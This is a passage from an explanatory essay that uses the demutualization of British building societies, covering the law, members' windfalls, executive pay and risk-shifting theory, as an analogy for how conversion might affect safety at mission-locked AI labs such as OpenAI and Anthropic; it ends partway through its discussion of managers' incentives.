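# Demutualized building societies as a forecast for mission-locked AI labs that convert

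## Mutual lenders, mission-locked AI labs and what conversion changes

A building society is a British lender that takes in savings and lends mainly on homes. It is a mutual, which means that its customers ("members") own it and it has no outside shareholders or tradeable shares. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the largest building societies demutualized, becoming shareholder-owned banks either by floating on the stock market or by selling themselves to a company that already had shareholders. By early 2009, none of the ten was still an independent company.

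The history bears on two American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both adopted legal arrangements meant to keep profit from coming before a stated purpose, and both have since given investors a freer claim on the business. If giving up customer ownership made cautious lenders less cautious, a similar change might make AI developers less careful about safety. The strength of that inference depends on details of both kinds of firm.

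### Who owns a building society

Anyone with a savings account or a mortgage at a building society is usually a member. HM Treasury's *Building Society Capital and related issues* (2010) explains that members own the society collectively and have one vote each, however much they have saved or borrowed. The directors owe their duty to the society and have to balance one class of member against another, which is difficult because savers want high interest rates and borrowers want low ones. Until the 1980s societies mostly coped by holding rates steady and letting would-be borrowers queue, according to the Bank of England's article *The development of the building societies sector in the 1980s* (November 1990).

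Building societies have no shareholders because of how they started. In the late eighteenth century, small groups of workers pooled their savings to buy a house for each member and wound the society up once everybody had one. Outsiders put in no capital, so they had no claim on what was left. The first permanent society, one with no planned end, dates from 1845. By 1910 Britain had more than 1,700 societies with over 600,000 members.

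A permanent society has no shareholders to supply a cushion against losses, so it has to build one from its own profits. It pays no dividend, so any profit left after giving members better rates goes into reserves. HM Treasury put retained profit at about 85% of the sector's capital in 2010. Nearly all the rest came from permanent interest-bearing shares, which despite the name work more like bonds with no end date. The larger societies sold them mainly to professional investors, who got a fixed payment each year but no votes in proportion to their money.

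While a society stays mutual, nobody can cash in its reserves. An ordinary "share" in a society is typically a savings account, and a member who closes it takes out the balance and leaves the reserves behind. A large society in the 1990s therefore held reserves built up over several generations, and many of the contributors were dead. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed*, written from the co-operative movement's side, objects that boards proposing demutualization offered current members a payment out of profits earned from people who could no longer vote, and ignored future members.

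HM Treasury acknowledged that member ownership also has a weakness. Each saver has only one vote, and in 2010 the national compensation scheme protected deposits up to £50,000, so savers have little reason to monitor the managers.

### What the 1986 Act allowed and what it limited

In the 1970s building societies held about 80% of Britain's mortgage debt, partly because official controls limited bank lending. The government abolished the main control in 1980, and by the start of 1982 banks had taken around 40% of new mortgage lending. Societies could not easily respond, because the law restricted them to mortgage lending and, until a tax change in 1983, largely to ordinary savings for their funding.

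Parliament responded with the Building Societies Act 1986, in force from January 1987, which widened what societies could do and also allowed them to convert into companies. Under section 97, *Transfer of business to commercial company*, a society could transfer its whole business to a company, either an existing one or one it had set up for the purpose, if its members agreed. *The Building Societies Act 1986*, a summary of the law by the Building Societies Association, the trade body, gives the thresholds as they stood in 2009. For a transfer to a new company, at least half of all eligible savers had to vote, and three quarters of those voting had to approve, as did more than half of the borrowers who voted. For five years after the transfer, no investor could hold more than 15% of the new company, although this protection lapsed early if the company bought another financial firm.

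A society that stayed mutual had to limit its wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial markets rather than from ordinary savers, and keep a minimum share of its lending on homes. Neither rule applied to banks, and both loosened over time. As first enacted, the *Building Societies Act 1986* capped everything other than first mortgages to owner-occupiers at 10% of a society's commercial assets and let the Treasury raise that cap to 25%.

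| Rules in force | Maximum wholesale funding | Minimum lending on homes | Maximum total funding per £1 of retail savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | 20% of funds | 90% of commercial assets, in first mortgages to owner-occupiers | £1.25 |
| November 1990 | 40% of funds | 82.5%, on the same definition | £1.67 |
| After a further Act in 1997 | 50% of funds | 75% of business assets, in loans fully secured on homes, owner-occupied or let | £2.00 |

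The last column follows from the funding ceiling. If *R* is a society's retail savings and *w* is the largest fraction of its funds that it may raise elsewhere, its total funding cannot exceed *R*/(1 − *w*). A society at the ceiling can therefore grow only as fast as its retail savings, while a bank can keep growing for as long as it can borrow in the markets.

"Business assets" excludes cash and other liquid holdings, buildings and the like, so the 75% requirement applies only to the loan book. Societies also face restrictions on trading currencies, commodities and derivatives, except for hedging. In 2007 Parliament gave the Treasury power to raise the wholesale ceiling to 75%, which by the same arithmetic would allow £4 of funding for each £1 of savings. In 2010 the Treasury saw no need to use this power. A draft order of July 2026 would exclude some sources of money from the calculation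 but leave the core requirements unchanged, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Building Societies Act 1986* (2026).

The 1997 rules reached most societies only in the autumn of 1998, after most of the ten converting societies had converted. The 75% and 50% figures usually given for what they escaped are therefore slightly wrong for most of the ten.

The evidence is mixed on how much the limits held societies back. In November 1987 the Treasury minister Peter Lilley told Parliament that the 20% ceiling constrained only a few societies but hindered the planning of many more (Hansard, 1987). The industry had asked for 30%, and the regulator went to 40%. Three years later societies as a group were getting just 18.2% of their funds from wholesale markets, and in 1989 none of the fifteen largest had gone above 24%. Both figures are far below the legal limit, which suggests that much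 of the societies' caution at the time was self-imposed. The figures don't show whether that caution came from mutual ownership, from habit or from a booming home-loan market that left little reason to try anything else.

Only Abbey National had converted by then, in July 1989. The Bank of England thought more conversions were possible but that "widespread moves seem unlikely in the near future", though it noted in a footnote that a poor market might only have delayed them. But conversions resumed in 1995, and the assets of the remaining societies fell from £318 billion in 1996 to about £156 billion in 1998. In *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell count ten of the fifteen largest societies among the converts and put their share of the industry's assets at about 80%. The societies' stated reasons for converting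 included better access to capital, lighter regulation and more freedom to compete with banks.

When a building society converted, outside shareholders replaced members as owners, and votes became proportional to shareholdings. Shareholders expected dividends, so the company could no longer put all its profit into reserves. The new company was also a bank, so the limits on a building society's funding and lending no longer applied. Because these changes came together, the effect of ownership is hard to isolate. If a converted society took more risk afterwards, the cause could be its new owners, its new legal freedom or both.

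### Two labs with a mission lock

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from putting profit before a stated purpose. OpenAI began with a strict one. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to pay, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pushed back, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the terms that Delaware accepted in October 2025. The for-profit arm became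 a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, along with the power to remove them. The new structure has no caps on returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the mission and commercial success "advance together" under this structure, which is roughly the claim in dispute.

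Anthropic has been a PBC from the start and was never a nonprofit. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement"; the current wording is "the long-term benefit of humanity". A PBC charter alone is a fairly loose lock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, but this duty does not put the purpose first. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and elects a majority of the board. The charter and the trust both survived the company's listing on Nasdaq, where its shares began trading on November 19, 2026 after an offering that raised a record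 $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). "Conversion" therefore fits Anthropic only in the broad sense of any change that gives investors uncapped or publicly traded claims on a firm founded under a mission lock.

### The argument from the lenders to the labs

The case for expecting trouble at the labs has six steps, and quite different kinds of evidence bear on them.

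1. Insiders gain from conversion. For the societies the evidence is what members received and what happened to managers' pay; for the labs, it is who holds equity and what the equity is worth.
2. Conversion changes incentives. This is mostly a matter of economic theory, about who keeps the gains from a gamble and who bears the losses. There is some testing behind it: Shiwakoti and colleagues cite work from 1997 by the economist Benjamin Esty, who found that shareholder-owned American savings institutions had more incentive to take risk than mutual ones.
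3. Converted lenders took more risk. Balance sheets can show this, provided that someone compares the converted societies with their own earlier selves and with similar lenders that did not convert.
4. Most converted lenders did not last. The corporate record settles the bare fact. What it means is less clear, because a sale to a healthy buyer is not a collapse, and because mergers among the mutuals were common too. The number of societies fell from 110 in 1989 to 59 in 2007, and conversions account for only a small part of that.
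5. AI labs share the relevant features. Here the evidence is legal: charters, securities filings and agreements with state officials.
6. So the labs' safety behaviour should worsen. The direct evidence is what they spend on safety and how they decide on releases after converting. In early December 2026 that record covered about thirteen months at OpenAI and just over two weeks at Anthropic.

The argument depends most on whether new owners changed the lenders' conduct, and whether the labs resemble the lenders in whatever respect caused the change. The gains to insiders help to explain why conversions happen, but they imply little about how a firm behaves afterwards. The disappearance of the ten societies is the most striking fact, but probably the least necessary to the argument. The worry about the labs would stand even if all ten had taken bigger risks and survived. And if they had failed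 purely because funding markets froze in 2007, with no change in their appetite for risk, their failure would imply very little about AI.

The comparison is imperfect because mutual ownership protected a building society's members, who could vote, while a lab's mission lock is meant to protect everyone, and the public has no vote. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Their lack of a vote might make the lock weaker, since they can't defend it themselves, or stronger, since nobody can offer them a payment to give it up, as the societies' boards did with their members.

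"Worsen" also needs a baseline. The forecast is that a converted lab will be less careful than it would have been without converting, which could be true even if its safety work improves every year. For the lenders, Shiwakoti and colleagues provide a rough check by comparing the ten converted societies with the ten largest that stayed mutual and seven big banks from 1987 to 2007. There are two AI cases, OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither can be compared with a closely matched lab that kept its old arrangement.

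## How conversion paid members and managers

A building society could convert only if its members voted for it, so a board that wanted to convert had to give them a reason. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) quotes a senior Halifax manager who, some time before that society's own conversion, called most of the arguments "fairly arcane as far as our members are concerned" and thought that only the release of value would persuade them. Members received that value as a windfall, meaning cash or shares given to them because the society converted. Managers gained too, mostly through later pay and share schemes, but their gains are harder to interpret.

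### The steps of a conversion

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) now supervises building societies, and its *Transfer procedures* (2015) sets out the sequence. Some details have changed since the 1990s.

The board has to start a transfer, because the 1986 Act gives members no way to do so. Directors are supposed to weigh the interests of present and future members before recommending a transfer. They then sign a conditional agreement with the company that will take over the business.

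Before members vote, the society sends them a transfer document. It covers the alternatives the board considered, who will receive what, what the directors stand to gain, what the conversion will cost, and how interest rates might change once the company has dividends to pay. Shiwakoti's *Building Societies' Demutualization and Managerial Private Interest* (2005) puts Halifax's conversion costs at £153 million, or 27% of its post-tax profit. The regulator checks that the document's central statement is complete and balanced, but it has no power to consider whether the deal is wise or fair, which is left to the members' vote.

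Savers and borrowers vote separately, and a member who is both votes once in each capacity. Until December 1997, only 20% of eligible savers had to vote on a flotation, not the 50% described earlier. HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* (1997) raised the minimum to 50%, but by then the regulator had already confirmed eight of the ten transfers. Since three quarters of voting savers had to approve, the order raised the smallest share of eligible savers who could pass a flotation from 15% to 37.5%. A sale to an existing company is harder to pass. Under the 2015 rules, half of all eligible savers, or savers who hold 90% of the balances, have to vote in favour.

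Members also vote on what the directors get. Compensation for loss of office needs approval from 75% of those voting. The society must also hold a vote on any pay rise or share options for directors in the transfer terms, but the directors receive these even if members vote against them, as long as the transfer itself goes through.

Once the regulator confirms the transfer, every savings account becomes a bank deposit of the same amount, and the windfall is extra. Members receive shares in a flotation and may receive cash in a sale. The law also guarantees a cash bonus to savers who could not vote, such as children. If *b* is the saver's balance, *R* the society's reserves and *S* the total of all savers' balances, the bonus is *b* × *R*/*S*. With reserves at 6% of balances, a child with £500 would get £30. Adults could get much more, because a society could give every member the same number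 of free shares, regardless of their savings.

### What members received and what they gave up

Bradford & Bingley, the last society to convert, gave its members an average of 250 shares each in December 2000. These were worth £610 after the first day's trading, well short of the £2,000 members had heard about when they first voted on the idea. The Independent's *Mortgage Survey* reported an expected average windfall of about £750 at Birmingham Midshires, which Halifax had bought, and a survey suggesting that more than half of the recipients would spend all of it. *From demutualisation to meltdown* (Klimecki and Willmott, 2009) reports that some windfalls ran to thousands of pounds. Cook and colleagues cite an estimate that societies across the sector had built up £16 billion of reserves over 150 years.

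Before 1986 members had no realistic way to get at those reserves. One legal route to winding up a healthy society required signatures from three quarters of the members, who also had to hold two thirds of the shares. Another went through the courts. Cook and colleagues describe members' ownership of the surplus then as "more or less completely theoretical". The 1986 Act gave members a practical way to claim the surplus, so whoever was a member at the time could share in what earlier generations had built up.

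A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation was. Suppose that a society would be worth £800 million as a company and has one million voting members, so that conversion pays each of them £800. Suppose also that staying mutual saves a member £20 a year through better interest rates. At a discount rate of 5%, ten years of that saving is worth

£20 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ £154

today, which is less than a fifth of the windfall. Even if the £20 continued for ever it would be worth only £400, and £246 of that would go to whoever held the membership after year ten. A present member who expects to leave by then has no financial reason to count it.

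The result depends heavily on the £20. That figure would fit a saver with £4,000 who earns an extra half a percentage point of interest, but a borrower could have far more at stake. A 1999 KPMG survey cited by Cook and colleagues found that societies' interest margin, roughly the gap between what they charge borrowers and what they pay savers, was half a percentage point narrower than that of the large commercial lenders. If the whole half point came off a £50,000 mortgage, it would save £250 a year and outweigh an £800 windfall in about three and a half years. This is close to a published calculation they also cite, which found that conversion typically left a mortgage payer worse off after four years.

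Borrowers were consistently less keen on conversion than savers were. When Bradford & Bingley's members voted in April 1999, 62% of all voters backed conversion, but 60% of voting borrowers wanted to stay mutual.

### Carpetbaggers and the charity clause

People began to open accounts with the minimum balance, often £100, purely to collect a windfall, and the press called them carpetbaggers. Half a percentage point of interest on £100 is worth 50p a year. At Bradford & Bingley's average payout, the same balance would have brought in shares worth £610, and the saver would have kept the £100.

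Parliament had tried to prevent this in the 1986 Act, which said that if a conversion gave members a right to shares "in priority to other subscribers", only members of at least two years' standing could have that right. Abbey National wanted to give free shares to all its members, and went to court in 1989 to find out whether it could. The judge found the provision "very obscure" and decided that newer members could take priority over the general public, as long as they did not take priority over anyone else with share rights under the scheme, which left very little of the safeguard. Klimecki and Willmott note that the government of the day did not amend the law. Parliament rewrote the rule in 2013, thirteen years after the last conversion, so that a saver with an ordinary account needs two years' membership to receive any shares.

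Boards had led all the early conversions, but by the late 1990s carpetbaggers were running their own campaigns. A society could require no more than 100 members to sign a demand for a special meeting. The campaigners could not start a transfer themselves, but they could propose a resolution calling on the board to do so, or try to vote the directors out. Such a campaign led to the 1999 vote at Bradford & Bingley, where 62% voted for conversion against the board's advice. The law required three quarters, so the vote did not bind the directors, but they decided to go ahead anyway. Members of Nationwide and Britannia voted against similar proposals. Klimecki and Willmott attribute part of the difference to preparation, because Nationwide's chief executive had campaigned against the carpetbaggers for several years, while Bradford & Bingley's directors were poorly organised.

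The defence that lasted was charitable assignment. From 1997, societies began to require new members to sign any future windfall over to a charity. Earlier members kept their claim, but carpetbaggers no longer had any reason to join. The clause is unusual as a lock because it lets new members vote on conversion but removes their reward for approving it. It also gets stronger as earlier members leave, because more of the remaining voters would get no payment from conversion and might face higher mortgage rates. These newer members can block a conversion long before they become a majority, since that takes only a little over a quarter of the savers who vote.

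Shiwakoti and colleagues count no demutualizations after 2000. They attribute this to the charity clause and to the small size of most of the remaining societies, which could not realistically have floated on their own. Size can't explain why Nationwide, the largest of those left, stayed mutual. The higher turnout requirement probably helped too, and the disappointing payout at Bradford & Bingley may have. In 2001 Cook and colleagues still thought the future of the mutual form was in "some doubt", so the defences have held up better than informed people expected at the time.

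### Managers' pay

Directors who held accounts could collect windfalls like other account holders, but share options were usually worth more. When Lloyds Bank bought Cheltenham & Gloucester in 1995, the society's chief executive stood to receive options worth four times his basic salary. The *Financial Times* put them at £1.4 million. He and his immediate family were also due £37,600 in cash bonuses, and the chairman and his family were due £55,000.

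At Abbey National, the directors' gains built up over several years. Shiwakoti, in *A study on the Determinants of Executives' Remuneration Before and After Demutualisation*, cites research showing that the annual cost of the bank's directors rose from £1.16 million in 1989 to £2.37 million in 1995. By January 1994, its chief executive owned 111,980 shares and had options on another 323,808. From 1991 to 1995, the bank's financial performance declined relative to that of the mutual societies.

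Critics of conversion could have picked the worst cases, so broader comparisons are more useful. *Conversion, performance and executive compensation in UK building societies* (Shiwakoti, Ashton and Keasey, 2004) tested whether company performance could justify the large pay rises that boards and chief executives received after conversion. It concluded that performance could not justify them, and that the prospect of higher pay may have helped drive the conversions.

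Shiwakoti's 2005 study compares chief executives' pay from 1993 to 2000 at four societies that floated in 1997 (Alliance & Leicester, Halifax, Northern Rock and Woolwich) and fifteen that stayed mutual. Pay includes salary, bonuses, benefits and an estimated value for share options and long-term share plans.

| Average per society, in 2000 prices | Four converted | Fifteen mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's pay, 1993 | £296,540 | £172,360 |
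| Chief executive's pay, 2000 | £1,166,250 | £284,600 |
| Rise in pay, 1993–2000 | 293% | 65% |
| Rise without share options and share plans | 140% | 65% |
| Total assets, 1993–96 | £43.1bn | £6.1bn |
| Total assets, 1997–2000 | £61.5bn | £8.2bn |
| Return on assets, 1993–96 | 6.13% | 6.09% |
| Return on assets, 1997–2000 | 6.12% | 5.68% |

Size explains some of the gap in chief executives' pay between the two groups, since the converted societies were about seven times as large as the mutual ones. It explains much less of the change in pay. Between the two halves of the period, average assets grew by 43% at the converted societies and 34% at the mutual ones, while chief executives' pay grew by 123% and 31% respectively. Hiring better managers doesn't seem to explain the increase either. Two of the four converted societies changed chief executive around the time of conversion, and both promoted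 an existing director.

Complexity is harder to rule out as a reason for the higher pay, because the study doesn't measure it. A listed bank has to deal with shareholders and run a wider range of business, and might reasonably pay its managers more for that. Its board will also look at what other listed companies pay. Shiwakoti cites studies of privatised British utilities that found pay rises of 156% at water companies and 230–280% at electricity companies, not counting share options. Those firms had never been mutual, so much of the jump may come from joining the stock market, whatever kind of organisation a firm was before.

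Shiwakoti goes further and reports that performance had no positive effect on pay at the converted societies, and that after conversion pay was higher where return on assets and growth were lower. This result is weak because it is based on only sixteen observations, from four societies over four years. The study also measures return on assets before deducting interest paid to savers, so a mutual that cut its mortgage rates would appear to perform worse.

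Other studies give mixed support to the contrasting claim that mutual societies tied pay to performance. *Mutuality, Performance and Executive Compensation* (Ingham and Thompson, 1995) found only a weak link at societies between 1986 and 1990. *Executive Remuneration And Firm Performance* (Drake and Amess, 2009) found a strong link between profit and the top director's pay between 1991 and 1996, but none for the average board member. The size of the pay rise after conversion is much better established than any theory of what the pay was for.

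### How American insiders gained

American thrifts, savings institutions that mainly make home loans, rewarded insiders at the moment of conversion. Since 1974 the standard procedure has barred a converting thrift from giving its reserves to its depositors, who receive only a right to buy the new shares before outsiders can. The regulator adopted this rule partly to stop people from moving their savings around in search of windfalls, and in that respect it worked.

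The windfall went to whoever bought the shares. Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox, in *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, give the example of a thrift with a net worth of $6 million that sells $6 million of shares. The buyers' money goes into the thrift, so for $6 million they get a company with $12 million of equity. In general, when a thrift with a net worth of *N* sells shares for *S*, the buyers gain *N*/*S* on their money if the market values the company at book value.

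Usually fewer than 5% of depositors bought any shares. Managers and directors bought about 20% of the total, Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, wrote in 1992. She cites the main evidence on prices, a study by Masulis (1987) of 78 conversions between 1976 and 1983, in which shares rose by an average of 5.6% on their first day of trading and 11.4% over the first twenty days. At the twenty-day average, insiders who bought a fifth of a $10 million issue would have gained $228,000 in about a month.

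Average gains were far below the 100% of the worked example, partly because many thrifts of that period had little net worth left to capture. Buyers gained more when thrifts had more net worth. Crofton and colleagues put the average first-day gain at 20.8% for 1991–2004, when mutual thrifts had capital of over 10% of their assets.

It is less certain whether insiders kept these gains. Simons looked at 55 New England thrifts that converted in 1986, and by March 1987 their shares averaged 62% above the offer price. A year later, after the 1987 crash, the average gain for the 50 that still traded was 7%, and half were below the offer price. In the proxy statements she examined, insiders had increased their holdings at 29 thrifts and reduced them at 8, which she takes as a sign of overconfidence rather than deceit. Carhill and Hasan (1997), in *Mutual to stock conversion, information cost, and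 thrift performance*, also found very poor long-run returns on converted thrifts, mainly because shareholder ownership brought extra running costs.

### The reasons that managers gave

British managers said they needed capital and the freedom to diversify. Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Northern Rock and Woolwich all cited access to capital. This is in principle a good reason for a mutual to convert, but the societies that converted needed capital less than the ones that didn't. Cook and colleagues cite a 1999 analysts' report which found that the converting societies had stronger capital bases, and that after converting they all aimed to reduce their capital ratios. A society that wanted more capital could also sell permanent interest-bearing shares, as Nationwide did. However, Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK* summarises a 2004 report in which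 a group of British parliamentarians concluded that the drive for new capital, not regulation, was the main factor.

The case for diversification looks somewhat better, since surveys found that the larger societies felt held back by the legal limits on their business. Northern Rock later made an efficiency argument too, telling the trade magazine MPA that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency". The record does little to support that claim. One study cited by Cook and colleagues found that societies had much lower costs relative to income than banks did between 1970 and 1994.

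Conversion also protected managers' jobs for a while, because large shareholdings in a newly floated society were restricted for five years. Cook and colleagues suggest that Northern Rock and Alliance & Leicester, both mid-sized, may have converted partly to avoid a contested takeover. Klimecki and Willmott quote John Wrigglesworth, who followed building societies for the investment bank UBS in the 1990s, as saying that the main reasons were "excessive pay, share options and testosterone".

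He may have been right about some of them, but the pay figures cannot show whether he was, because a chief executive who sincerely thought the society needed room to grow would have received the same rise as one who only wanted the money.

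## Why shareholder ownership can raise risk-taking

Conversion changes who gains and who loses when a lender takes a risk. A lender owes fixed amounts to some people, mainly its depositors. Whatever is left after it pays those debts belongs to the holders of the residual claim. In a mutual the same people hold both claims, but in a company the shareholders hold the residual claim and need not have any money on deposit. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, expected shareholder-owned thrifts to take more risk for this reason, and found that thrifts put more money into risky assets when they converted.

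The argument is strong when savers have no deposit insurance, but weaker when they do. A modern mutual's caution therefore probably comes more from its managers and the law than from its members.

### How shareholders can gain from a bad gamble

The theory goes back to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which analyses why companies raise money through a mixture of debt and shares. Jensen and Meckling argue that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would be drawn to investments with a huge payoff and very little chance of success. The owner would keep most of the gain if one succeeded, but would lose only the $10,000 if it failed, leaving the creditors to bear the rest of the loss.

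Suppose a lender has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 95. Under a safe plan, its assets will grow to 101. Under a risky plan, they will be worth either 110 or 88 with equal probability, an average of 99. For simplicity, deposits pay no interest and everyone cares only about their average payoff.

| Who gets what | Safe plan | Risky plan succeeds | Risky plan fails | Risky plan on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
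| Everyone together, before any insurance | 101 | 110 | 88 | 99 |
| Company: shareholders | 6 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Company: uninsured depositors | 95 | 95 | 88 | 91.5 |
| Mutual: uninsured members | 101 | 110 | 88 | 99 |
| Mutual: insured members | 101 | 110 | 95 | 102.5 |

The shareholders prefer the risky plan, although it is worth 2 less than the safe one. When it fails they get nothing, but they don't have to make up the missing 7. Economists call this risk-shifting: taking gambles whose gains go to the owners and whose losses fall partly on others. Jensen and Meckling express it as an equation. Let *V* be the value of the whole firm, *B* the value of what the creditors hold and *S* the value of the shares, with 1 for the safe plan and 2 for the risky one. Then

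*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂)

which in the example is 1.5 = 3.5 − 2. Shareholders gain from a wasteful gamble whenever it takes more from the creditors than it destroys.

Members who own the whole lender and have no insurance cannot gain this way, because anything they take from depositors comes from themselves. They therefore compare 101 with 99 and choose the safe plan.

The temptation depends heavily on how much capital the lender has. If it owes *D*, where *D* is at least 88, the shareholders get 101 − *D* from the safe plan and (110 − *D*)/2 on average from the risky one, so they prefer the risky plan only if *D* is more than 92. If the lender has more than 8 of capital, they have enough of their own money at stake to choose the safe plan without outside pressure. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger,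 2025) likewise describes the incentive as strongest when a bank is short of capital. The converting British societies' strong capital should therefore have made risk-shifting less attractive until the societies reduced that capital as planned.

### What creditors can do about it

Depositors who expected the lender to choose the risky plan would demand a promise of 102, because they would get only 88 if it failed and would want to receive 95 on average. That would leave the shareholders with (110 − 102)/2 = 4 on average. If the shareholders could bind themselves to the safe plan, depositors would accept a promise of 95 and the shareholders would get 6. Jensen and Meckling call the difference of 2 an agency cost. When creditors have foresight, the owners end up paying it, so they have a good reason to limit their own choices in advance.

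One way to do so is to write limits into the loan contract. Jensen and Meckling doubt that any contract could cover everything, because managers constantly make new decisions and creditors would almost have to run the firm themselves to control them all. Ordinary savers are in a worse position than bondholders, since few have the time or knowledge to read a bank's accounts.

Depositors can still take their money out. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, credits Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Agency Problems and Residual Claims*, with the idea that depositors control managers by withdrawing when a bank takes more risk than they like. *Bank Runs*, a 1988 article in the *Cato Journal*, adds that depositors are more likely to withdraw early as a bank's capital shrinks and its investments get worse, because the first to leave are the most likely to get all their money. This discipline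 works only if depositors monitor the bank and stand to lose money.

### What deposit insurance changes

Insured depositors get their 95 whichever plan the lender chooses, so they have no reason to demand more interest for risk or to withdraw. The insurer pays 7 when the risky plan fails, or 3.5 on average. *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance* (Sharma and Banerjee, 2019) cites Robert Merton's 1977 demonstration that deposit insurance works like a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. If the risky plan fails, the lender can in effect sell assets worth 88 to its insurer for the 95 it owes. It can make this right more valuable by taking more risk or holding less capital.

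A mutual can use that right too. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) argues that depositors who own a thrift have no incentive to gamble, because extra profit comes at the expense of their own interest. This is true of the uninsured members in the table. But insured members as a group get 102.5 on average from the risky plan and 101 from the safe one, a gain of 1.5, the same as shareholders would get. If the insurer charged 3.5 more for covering the risky plan, the gain would disappear in both cases. However, American deposit insurance long charged a fixed rate, which *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) describes as encouraging excessive risk.

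The example exaggerates what real members would gain, since it gives them the whole surplus. In a real building society, most of the extra profit would go into reserves that members cannot take with them when they leave, so an insured saver is close to indifferent between the two plans. Either way, insured members have no financial reason to stop their managers from gambling. If insured mutuals are nevertheless cautious, it must be because their managers prefer caution or the law requires it.

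### Why a mutual's managers might be careful

Jensen's wider point, as *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) summarises it, was that different forms of organisation suit different activities because they differ in how efficiently they manage conflicts of interest. The mutual form's obvious weakness is that hardly anybody supervises the managers. Rasmusen quotes the president of a San Diego savings and loan association as admitting that no member had attended an annual meeting in thirty years. When a member of another association asked for a list of fellow members in the 1950s, the managers refunded his deposit and expelled him, and he lost his case in court.

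Rasmusen asked how such organisations had flourished in America before deposit insurance, when savers could easily have gone elsewhere. He argues that the managers' comfortable position made the organisations safe. He uses "perks" for anything managers receive above their market wage, such as an inflated salary, light work or jobs for relatives. The law limits how much they can take, so they gain little from a very profitable year but lose a lifetime of perks if the bank fails.

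He illustrates this with a numerical model in which savers deposit 20 and cannot see what the bank does with it. A safe project turns the 20 into 24. A bad project turns it into 36 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 19. The bank pays its manager a wage of 1. Shareholders who have put in no money of their own will choose the bad project whatever they have promised, because they keep any surplus and can declare bankruptcy if it fails. Savers know this, so the most that a shareholder-owned bank can credibly offer them is what the bad project leaves after the wage. That is 35 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, an average of 18, which is less than they put in.

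A mutual's manager, who takes perks of 0.5 on top of the wage, chooses the safe project and can promise savers 22.5 for certain. (Rasmusen prints 21.5, apparently because he deducts the wage twice.) So savers are willing to accept a badly run bank if bad management comes with safety. They also don't need to know whether the manager is a good person. Rasmusen thinks "a risk-averse scoundrel" would serve them better than an altruist who likes high-yield, high-risk securities.

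The result reverses if savers can see how the bank invests before they agree to an interest rate. Shareholders can then put in 12 of their own money to absorb losses and choose a third project, which returns either 0.8 or 1.7 times the money invested. Its average return is 1.25, slightly better than the safe project's 1.2. Depositors get 24 even if the project fails, and the mutual loses its customers. The mutual's advantage in this model comes entirely from savers' lack of information, and deposit insurance removes that advantage because insured savers no longer need to care how the bank invests.

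History before deposit insurance fits the model fairly well. In 1933, 27.7% of American commercial banks (4,000) failed, but only four of the 500 or so mutual savings banks did. Some of that safety came from the law. New York, for example, restricted what its savings banks could buy. Maryland did not, yet between 1830 and 1860 the Savings Bank of Baltimore kept roughly nine tenths of its portfolio in mortgages, bank deposits, government bonds and secured loans. One bank is weak evidence, but it suggests some managers were cautious without legal pressure.

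One weakness of relying on the managers is that they are careful only while they have a good job to protect. If the lender in the table owed 105 instead of 95, it would certainly fail under the safe plan, while the risky plan would save the manager's job half the time. For this reason, Rasmusen expected struggling American mutuals to make exceptionally risky loans unless regulators stopped them.

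Competition may also reduce the perks. *A Reexamination of S&L Ownership structure and expense preference behavior* (2003) confirmed that managers of mutual savings and loan associations spent too much on themselves in 1979–80, but found that such spending declined across the industry as deregulation increased competition. Balla and colleagues cite work by the economist Loretta Mester showing that by 1991 shareholder-owned associations were on average less efficient than mutual ones. Managers with smaller perks have less to lose by taking risks, although an ordinary salary and a secure job may be enough to keep many of them careful.

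Rasmusen's model also implied that mutual banks would gradually disappear if they lost their regulatory advantages and deposit insurance stayed. The number of mutuals has fallen a lot, but so has the number of shareholder-owned thrifts. Balla and colleagues count 547 American thrifts at the end of 2024, 388 of them still mutual. Mutuals have survived either because savers value something about them besides safety or because they are less wasteful than Rasmusen assumed.

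### How conversion changes managers' incentives

A company can pay its managers in shares or share options, which a mutual cannot do. Suppose a manager holds 1% of the shares in the example lender. Choosing the risky plan raises the average value of those shares from 0.06 to 0.075, but there is a 50% chance that the lender fails and the manager loses the job. A manager who cares only about money would choose the risky plan if having to move to the next best job would cost them less than 0.03.

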